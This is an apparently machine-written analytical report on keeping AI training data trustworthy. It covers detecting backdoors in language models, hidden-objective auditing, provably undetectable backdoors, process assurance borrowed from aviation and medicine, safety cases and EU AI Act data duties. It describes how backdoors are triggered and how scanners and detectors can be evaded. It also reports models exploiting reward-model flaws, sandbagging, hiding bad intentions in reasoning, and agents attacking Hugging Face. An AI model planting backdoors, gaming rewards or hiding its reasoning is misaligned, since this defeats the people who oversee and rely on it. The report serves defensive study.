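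A record of where the training data came from must exist before the investigation, because the source of a text is hard to identify from the text alone. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after another model had changed their style. Armstrong also retrained a model on its own output over three rounds, choosing the texts either by the classifier's uncertainty about their source or by a separate measure of how predictable they were. The two methods chose different texts but showed no clear difference in how quickly the models got worse, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

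A complete record is most useful for ruling out causes. If researchers discover a poisoned dataset and the developer can prove it never used that dataset, the dataset cannot have affected the model directly. It could still have affected the model indirectly if the base model's producer trained on it, or if a model trained on it generated some of the synthetic examples and passed on a trait through subliminal learning. The developer can rule out these routes only if the base model and the model that generated the examples also have complete records.

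## Testing the finished model for hidden behaviour

Many models come with no record that could rule out a cause. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger, or has good reason to distrust its supplier's paperwork, can still test the model itself. Such product evidence can also reveal faults that would not appear in even a perfect record, such as the programming assistant's backdoor.

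A test that finds a working trigger settles the matter, but a clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose a share p of comparable models have a backdoor, the test misses a share m of the backdoors, and it wrongly flags a share f of the clean models. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a backdoor is

p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. If a test misses half of all backdoors but never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%.

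### Questioning the model

A behavioural test needs only prompts and the model's answers, so customers without access to the weights can run one. It works well for faults that appear in ordinary use, such as political bias. To find a backdoor, the tester has to type something close to the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. The tester would also have to recognise the bad answer, which may be code with a subtle flaw.

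Real backdoors don't require as exact a trigger as this calculation assumes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time, though some larger models were less sensitive.

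Testing with ordinary prompts does little to rule out a backdoor. If 30,000 such prompts produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary prompts would cause one. But an attacker can use the trigger at will, however rare it is in ordinary prompts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate, but the company can still sell applicants a tiny change, such as different last digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

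Two recent methods, BAIT and ICLScan, use cleverer searches. BAIT looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger, using the probabilities the model gives to each next token. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, because poisoned models learn it more easily than clean ones do. The tester has to know what the hidden behaviour is to use ICLScan. When Bullwinkel's team ran both methods on its own backdoored models, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of them, depending on the model family, and didn't finish within 24 hours on one family. ICLScan detected 0% to 67%. The team says both did worse than their developers had claimed, but it was comparing them with its own method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

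### Scanning for signs of a backdoor

The Microsoft method needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger.
2. Collect the fragments of text that keep recurring in the output.
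3. Put each fragment in front of some ordinary questions and look for three signs: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the normal one.
4. Try the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour strongly.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had learned to give a fixed reply to a trigger, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. Even if the true false alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 18.

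A second experiment was closer to the programming assistant's case. Six models had learned to write insecure code in response to a trigger. For five of them, the scanner found a phrase that at least doubled the rate of flaws. One of these phrases worked even though it did not resemble the real trigger.

The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, partly because models have many harmless behaviours that look similar. For example, a model will switch to Spanish when given the prompt "Respond Spanish:". The scanner's results count against this argument, since it found most of the backdoors without any information about the attacker's aim. But these backdoors were simple, and false alarms remain a reasonable worry for any search that covers every kind of unusual behaviour.

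The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters with fixed triggers. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Ten poisoned examples among 70,000 might leave little for the scanner to extract.

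Other researchers look at activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates while it answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites simple classifiers that use activations to recognise when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. This means that, given a random prompt that sets off the backdoor and one that doesn't, a classifier scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers did not need the trigger to build the classifiers, but the classifiers can detect the backdoor only when somebody enters the trigger, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to testing one before release.

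### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If an auditor has the base model, subtracting its weights from the suspect's leaves exactly what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives each token t a score s(t) for how strongly these changes act on it in the early layers. Raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore calculates the same scores for about five clean fine-tuned versions of the base model and uses

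z(t) = (s(t) − mean of the clean scores for t) / (standard deviation of the clean scores for t)

The method discards punctuation and short fragments, then outputs the token with the highest z. The auditor does not have to run the suspect model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. A version that adjusts for the size of the changes did not flag any of six clean models.

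Both models had fewer than 400 million parameters and had learned an artificial task. Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Model size may be a serious obstacle. Khilar cites related work on LoRA add-ons in which detection from the weights alone was perfect for models with 1.5 billion parameters but fell to an AUROC of 65% (chance is 50%) at 7 billion.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method works without the exact base model. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models a different set of prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ. Because a person then reads the ranked list, the researchers report the quality of the ranking instead of a detection rate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.78 for a backdoor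 triggered by gushing about Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. The researchers deliberately included some prompts on subjects close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain a few, and a collection without them would reveal much less.

Comparing a finished model with its base model is reliable only partly, because the result depends on whether the base is clean. If the base already had the backdoor, subtracting its weights removes the evidence. The auditor therefore needs provenance records to identify the base model and decide whether to trust it.

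### The auditing game of 2025

A model can also have a hidden aim with no trigger. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested ways of finding such an aim. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The documents claimed that reward models give high scores to answers with certain oddities, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these supposed flaws. It learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models would supposedly score highly, and it also exploited flaws from the documents that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

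Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and failed to identify the aim. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into recognisable concepts.

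The training data was valuable because it explained the model's odd behaviours. A tester might notice the chocolate and several other oddities without connecting them, but the invented documents described them all as things reward models score highly. The experiment doesn't show how much the data contributed on its own, since the fourth team also lacked the weights. It probably also overstates how much the data would help against a real attacker, who would have no reason to leave documents that spell out the aim.

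*AuditBench* (2026) turns this kind of audit into a benchmark. It provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates them with different tools. The agent succeeded most often with tools that only send prompts and study the answers, so outside testing may still be useful despite the fourth team's failure in 2025. The agent sometimes failed to make good use of correct hypotheses that a tool produced, so a tool's accuracy in isolation may overstate what an audit will achieve with it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the game format to models that deliberately do badly in tests.

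### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might close some of these gaps, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors will defeat every practical test unless standard cryptographic assumptions are wrong. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test,

chance of flagging a backdoored model ≈ chance of flagging a clean model

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Any efficient test that caught 90% of these backdoors would also flag about 90% of clean models. In the formula at the start of this section, m would then equal 1 − f, so a clean result would leave the chance of a backdoor at p.

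Their first theorem covers any classifier, but only when testers can do no more than send it inputs and see its outputs. The trainer adds a mechanism that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, changes the answer. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so no feasible number of queries will find an input that triggers it. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Someone who examined the network itself might still notice the mechanism.

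The second theorem covers testers who have all the weights and the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. One type has a single hidden layer and makes a yes-or-no decision from the sign of

Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input. An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks random but depends on a secret key. Adding the key to any input reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the decision. Distinguishing the two distributions would require solving lattice problems, which are the basis of much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The researchers prove a similar result for another single-layer network under a different assumption.

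Large language models have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that their second kind of backdoor would survive such training, and they call the result a proof of concept. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the idea to deep networks, but only those whose first layer is a random table that compresses the input.

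The theorems also assume that the trainer is the attacker. In ordinary poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the data, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that such backdoors would not be undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for cases where the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples. In those cases, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn the rule as well as the model did.

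However, the defender needs examples of the trigger to begin with, and someone testing the programming assistant would have none. Kaneko's proof concerns working out the whole rule from known triggers, not discovering that a backdoor exists.

### Whether enough testing makes records unnecessary

There is a good argument for judging a model only by what it does, because any harm to users comes from its outputs. The programming assistant has a backdoor despite its excellent records, while a model with no records may be perfectly safe. Developers might therefore do more good by spending money on tests, which also catch accidental faults, than on logs and signatures.

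This argument is largely right for faults that appear in ordinary use. Betley and colleagues, for example, discovered emergent misalignment by asking their model questions, not by reading its training data. But for backdoors, more testing of the same kind adds little. The Microsoft scanner missed 12% of the fixed-reply backdoors. If that rate held for all backdoors and false alarms were negligible, a clean scan would lower a 1% chance of a backdoor to about 0.12%. But if half of the backdoors that real attackers use are of kinds the scanner can't find, it would miss 56% of them, and the chance would fall only to about 0.56%. Running the scanner again would not help, and nobody knows what share of real attackers' backdoors it can't find.

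Records can also rule out attacks that tests cannot. The second theorem's backdoor depends on the trainer choosing the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not exclude this backdoor, unless the proof also covered where those numbers came from. They suggest that the client could supply the numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. Choi and colleagues' rule that the random seed must depend on a hash of the training data would also take much of this choice away from the trainer.

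## Process assurance through controls, audits and safety cases

Aviation regulators met the limits of testing decades before anyone worried about backdoors. For some critical equipment in airliners, they require less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why testing alone cannot establish such a low rate. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, its failures would come at random at a steady rate, and the tester began with no opinion about that rate. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

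t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Yet requiring no more than one failure per billion hours is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system with that failure rate has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

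Fixing faults found in testing brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults appear first. For one command and control system, increasing testing nearly twelvefold increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold.

A regulator who wants more confidence than this needs a reason to trust the software before the test starts, and the developer's methods may provide one. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much trust a good track record deserves. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products out of n, the chance that the next one is also reliable is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior opinion. Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, but only if the new product closely resembles the old ones. Adding a long failure-free test to this record helps, but not dramatically. AI developers would struggle to use the formula because they would count a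 model with an undiscovered backdoor as a success.

Aviation regulators accept evidence of disciplined development because they have nothing better. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled the criticism in their earlier paper that, because nobody could prove the failure rate required, the software standard of the time had regulators adopt an "insufficient method of certification" instead. They also pointed out that good practice aims to avoid and remove faults, so it is evidence that software has no faults rather than that it fails at a particular rate. The claim that nobody altered a dataset is also a claim of complete absence, so process evidence is better suited to showing that nobody tampered with a model than to showing how often the model will misbehave.

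### Tracing requirements in aviation software

The current standard is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. It grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author must check the work.

The developer breaks each requirement into more detailed requirements and writes code for them. The developer also links every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code to a requirement. The tests are based on the requirements, and the developer measures which code they exercise. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. If the tests never exercise some of the code, the developer must find out whether a test or a requirement is missing,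 or whether the code should not be there. A hidden function would therefore tend to show up as code without a requirement.

Requirements tracing and code coverage provide little assurance for a learned model. In a neural network that finds runways in camera images, the code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which engineers can trace to requirements in the usual way. But they can't trace an individual weight to a requirement. A few test images may execute every line of the code, so full coverage is almost no evidence of how the network behaves. A backdoor would change only the weights.

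One response is to set requirements for the records. Vonderhaar and colleagues turn the vague requirement that a model be interpretable into specific ones, such as that the pipeline save the training data and preprocessing steps. From such records, they reproduced the formula of a simple linear regression in a spreadsheet. This traces the model's behaviour to its data, but it works because one short formula describes everything the model does. For more complex models, they accept that nobody can simulate the behaviour directly from the records.

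### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a replacement for the missing trace, called learning assurance. It consists of planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the system meets its requirements in conditions beyond its training examples. The second edition of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, describes roughly these steps:

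1. Define the operating conditions. For the runway detector, these include altitude, weather, light and types of runway.
2. Collect, label and prepare data that covers those conditions, and separate it into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of model, the training method and the measures of success.
4. Train the model and select a version using the validation set.
5. Check the trained model on the test set, including its stability when inputs change slightly.
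6. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware, and examine what the conversion changed.
7. Test the converted model on that hardware and as part of the whole system.
8. Independently verify that the data and the learning process met their requirements throughout.

Several of the data requirements in the second step overlap with those for documentation and signed records. The developer must be able to trace the data from its origin through every operation to its final use. The developer must also set requirements for labelling, format, accuracy and resolution, and have mechanisms to prevent corruption during storage and processing. The data must be complete and representative of the operating conditions, and the training, validation and test sets must be sufficiently independent.

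These requirements would help a developer discover that the runway images include no snow. They would be less effective against an insider who adds ten images in which a certain pattern on the ground makes a runway disappear. The dataset would still be representative, so the independent verifier would have to notice the pattern. Tracing each image to its source and labeller does narrow the search.

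EASA has begun to turn the concept paper into rules. In November 2025 it published a general proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, with comments open until February 2026, and planned a second proposal to apply it to individual fields of aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a matching industry standard (ARP6983/ED-324), which was still a draft when the consultation opened. The concept paper assumes that learning stops before the system enters service, so a chatbot whose developer keeps fine-tuning it on user activity would have to repeat much of the process after each update.

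### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical device makers also face the problem of updates. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance that covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how and where they collected their data, how they cleaned and labelled it, and how they kept the test data independent of the training data. The guidance also lists data poisoning among the security threats manufacturers may need to address.

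Since December 2022, the law has also allowed manufacturers to ask the FDA to approve future changes along with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it every year on images from additional hospitals. The protocol would set out how the company will select the images, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company could release each new version that passes the agreed tests without another application. The advance approval does not cover versions that fail the tests or changes outside the plan.

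Here the regulator does accept a sound process in place of its own review of each new product. But the process includes product tests, with pass marks that the company cannot lower after seeing the results. This is a good model for AI developers for ordinary performance, but an update with a backdoor could still pass the tests.

### Controls inside the company

All of these arrangements depend on people following the process when the regulator is not watching. Banerjee and Aarne want AI companies to have strong access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider threat programmes, which look for warning signs among people with legitimate access. Several controls make it harder for one dishonest person to corrupt a model.

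With two-person approval, no dataset, code change or setting enters a training run until a second person has approved it. The approval should apply to the file's hash, because if the second person approves only a description, the first can swap the file afterwards.

Separation of duties means that no single person can control both an activity and the check on it. The engineer who runs the training should not be able to edit the filters or the logs, and the log administrator should not be able to start a run. A company that gives one team administrator rights over everything lacks this protection, even if the team fills in approval forms.

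Write-once storage keeps anyone from editing or deleting a record for a fixed period, so an investigator can rely on a log even if the suspect had access to it. Like a signature, write-once storage neither prevents nor detects false or missing entries, so software should write the log automatically as part of the training job.

Planted test samples, mentioned in the earlier section on data inspection, offer a rare chance to measure how well a control works. If a filter removes all of 100 planted poisoned documents, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it catches at least 97% of documents of that kind. If it removes all of 1,000, the figure is 99.7%. The people who run the filter must not know which documents are planted, and someone independent must keep a list of them so that any the filter misses can be removed before training and don't contaminate the model.

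An outside auditor can examine whether these controls exist and whether people use them. Auditors usually pick a sample of changes and ask for evidence that each was approved. If 2% of changes lacked approval, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them 70% of the time. If one engineer had bypassed approval once in 10,000 changes, the same sample would miss it more than 99% of the time. A training platform that rejects unapproved files protects much better against a single deliberate act, and the auditor can test it by trying to submit an unapproved file.

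Certificates for a whole company are less direct evidence about any particular model, because a company can meet a standard for how it manages AI and still train one model on a poisoned file. ISO 42001 is one such standard, and OpenAI wrote in its governance framework of May 2026 that its approach to risk draws on standards including this one.

A 2024 case at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, illustrates the insider risk that internal controls have to address. The company announced in October that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project and that it had dismissed him in August. It said that its commercial products and large models were unaffected, and that online reports of damage to runs on 8,000 chips, with losses of tens of millions of dollars, were seriously exaggerated. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging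 that he had altered code without authorisation.

Nearly everything known about the case comes from ByteDance. If its account is right, requiring approval for code changes might have prevented the interference, and keeping the research project separate from commercial work may have limited the damage. Write-once logs would also have been useful in court. But sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor. If an intern had added ten poisoned examples to a fine-tuning file, the model would still have worked, so his colleagues would have had no reason to check the logs.

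### Safety cases at the frontier developers

The leading AI companies have started to combine their process and product evidence in safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed borrowing the practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise tie the argument to a particular context. A safety case for a programming assistant that only suggests code would not cover an assistant that can also install code on a bank's servers.

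Anthropic published sketches of safety case arguments in 2024. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, because it thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible.

OpenAI moved towards requiring safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

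Several of the guidelines concern training data and records. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, both people and AI agents should review training datasets, and the developer should keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage. Automatic graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide bad intentions, and the developer would then lose valuable evidence.

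IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports another guideline, under which the pipeline would identify everything a misaligned model was later used for, such as generating data or grading other models. This is especially useful for integrity because the subliminal learning experiments suggest that a bad trait can pass to another model through data that looks harmless, so deleting the first model might not be enough.

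The guidelines also make it harder for a training team to approve its own work. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes a "dissent report" in which another staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to reply, and then senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. Auditors should have enough access to verify the case, and a newly discovered flaw that might invalidate it should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

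The guidelines mainly address models that misbehave during training and cover only reinforcement learning. A write-once transcript is good evidence of what an agent did but can't show whether the base model learned a backdoor from a web page months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

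OpenAI also has agreements with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the evaluation, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to staff. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will first assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, using evidence that includes records of interventions during training.

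OpenAI may redact confidential material from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The gap matters for the second of the five claims, that the record is complete, because Apollo receives selected models and relevant training data and so depends on OpenAI to have selected everything relevant.

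Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic instead assesses the dangers of its models and the protections against them in risk reports, and sets goals for improving those protections in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to keep central records of the company's most important development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. These records could cover gaps between separate teams' logs. They would also be an attractive target, and a model that helps to search them could overlook its own misconduct. Anthropic analyses a danger of this kind in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which considers whether the model might plant backdoors in code or training data to help a later model.

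### Training errors found afterwards

Developers can also break their own process by accident. When Anthropic tested early versions of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it found that they obeyed harmful system prompts too readily. It traced part of the problem to a fine-tuning dataset that someone had accidentally left out. An early version also sometimes behaved as if it were in a fictional scenario from Anthropic's research on deceptive models. Transcripts that the company had published from that research had ended up in the pre-training data.

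In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed a more serious error. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated rewards had access to the model's chain of thought, which the company had meant to prevent. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which it had already released.

None of these errors involved an attacker, and every signature on the training records could have been valid. The missing dataset and the exposed reasoning made the fourth claim false, because the company had not followed its intended training procedure. The published transcripts bear on the third claim, that the data was harmless. For Opus 4, testers noticed odd behaviour in the product before finding its cause in the process. A simple automatic comparison of the planned datasets with those actually loaded would have caught the omission earlier.

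Disclosures of such errors are valuable because they are almost the only public evidence of how often a careful developer's process fails. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, may add to this evidence. But a company that finds more errors may be looking harder, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of pipeline quality.

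### A safety case for the five claims

The company with the programming assistant could set out its own safety case as follows:

| Claim | Main evidence | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The record is authentic | Signatures in a public log, write-once storage | Someone took over a signer's account |
| 2. The record is complete | Automatic logging of every job, computing time that matches the recorded runs | Somebody trained on other machines |
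| 3. The recorded data was harmless | Reading samples, filters, planted tests, known annotators | The poison is rare and well disguised |
| 4. The weights came from that data by the stated procedure | Hardware reports, repeated training segments | The altered segment escaped the check, or the base model's history is unknown |
| 5. The deployed system is that model | Regular comparison of hashes for weights, prompt and filters | The same person controls the system and the comparison |

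The third claim is the weakest because it depends on people or filters recognising harmful examples among 70,000. For the other claims, a company can make a false record or an unauthorised change much harder to produce, and can often detect one automatically.

Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that each of the five claims is false at 1%, 5%, 30%, 5% and 1%, with the 30% for the claim about the data. These figures are invented, but the method is general. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most their sum, 42%, so the reviewer can be at least 58% confident in all five. Perfect evidence for the other four claims would raise this minimum only to 70%, while halving the doubt about the data would raise it to 73%. The company would therefore do better to spend additional money on a security specialist who reads the purchased examples than on a more elaborate signing system.

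Testing the finished assistant would add a second, partly independent argument, because it could reveal a backdoor even if the reviewer was wrong about the data. The limits of those tests would still apply.

### Whether a good process makes a safe model

The main criticism of process assurance is that nobody has measured how much it helps. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that recommended practices improve the chances of success. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, still did not agree on what following it proved about a system's reliability. Their earlier *Software Reliability and Dependability* had also listed more rigorous use of process evidence as a research need. The evidence is even weaker for learned models, as there are no statistics on how often models from well-controlled pipelines turn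 out to have backdoors, compared with models from careless ones.

Software that meets its requirements can still be unsafe if those requirements are flawed. Defenders of process assurance can point out that investigators have rarely, if ever, blamed a fatal airliner crash on code that failed to do what its requirements specified. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor, broadly as designed, and the fault lay in the design. In a learned model, training data largely takes the place of detailed requirements, and a disciplined pipeline will reproduce bad data as faithfully as good data, as happened with the programming assistant.

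A better reply is to measure the controls directly. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which US intelligence agencies attack AI companies' infrastructure and in which private security firms try to poison frontier models. If three out of ten attacks succeeded, a regulator would have a success rate for attacks on the process, and the company would know what to repair. That rate would hold only for attackers no more inventive than the testers, but it would still be much more useful than a list of policies.

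Other critics doubt that any procedure is enough on its own. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned in 2026. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that the industry has to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. A dissent report, for example, does little good if its author expects to suffer for writing it. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would be good but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

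Littlewood and Strigini wanted regulators to be open about the limits of inconclusive evidence rather than abandon it. If a developer cannot show that a system meets a strict requirement, a regulator can refuse to allow the system or set a less strict requirement for its first years of use. The second choice is a political decision about how much risk the public should accept, and Littlewood and Strigini thought it better to make that decision openly than to justify it by overstating the technical evidence.

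## Legal duties to record and disclose training data

Most of the records described so far are voluntary. The European Union and California now require some of them, but mainly to protect copyright and privacy and to prevent discrimination. Few of the provisions refer to data poisoning, and a developer can comply with nearly all of them without being able to show that its data wasn't poisoned.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

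The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its most detailed data duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams. Annex I also covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), in force from 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Article 111(2) gives older systems a grace period, and the Omnibus clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, if a type of system is on the market before its date, the rules do not apply to it until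 its design changes significantly.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to manage the collection, origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, examine it for bias, and identify gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. "Complete" means that the data covers the situations the system will encounter, not that the record lists all the data. Article 10 therefore bears mainly on the third claim, that the recorded data was harmless. Ten poisoned examples would presumably count as errors, but the article doesn't specify how hard a provider must look for them.

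Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep it for ten years. The documentation must describe the development steps, any pre-trained systems from other companies and, where relevant, the provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data. It is close to the bill of materials described earlier for the programming assistant. An investigator can test its list for completeness (the second claim) and compare its stated procedure with the weights (the fourth). However, Annex IV does not require hashes of the datasets, so an authority that receives a file years later may be unable to tell whether it is the one the provider trained on.

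Article 12 requires logs of events that occur while the system is in use, but not of training runs. These logs could help date a sudden change in behaviour, which is weak evidence about whether the deployed system is the model in the record (the fifth claim). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 15(5) explicitly mentions poisoning and requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components. This is relevant to the third and fourth claims. But the paragraph begins by referring to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", so it is unclear whether it covers a hidden loyalty that a chief executive had approved.

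Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. But under Article 74, national authorities can demand full access to the training, validation and testing datasets when their work requires it. An authority that knew of a poisoned document could search the datasets for it, which a reader of a public summary cannot do.

Providers still lack an agreed method for meeting Article 10, so each has to decide for itself how much inspection is enough. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards, and a provider that follows one will be presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The Commission originally wanted these standards by April 2025, and their lateness was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to finish them by the end of 2026. The Omnibus has also changed the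 text that the standards must follow. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides by the convenor of one of the working groups, quotes a version of the article that referred to paragraphs 2 to 5. The Omnibus has since removed paragraph 5 and added a reference to a new Article 4a.

### General-purpose models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to keep a confidential record and a public one.

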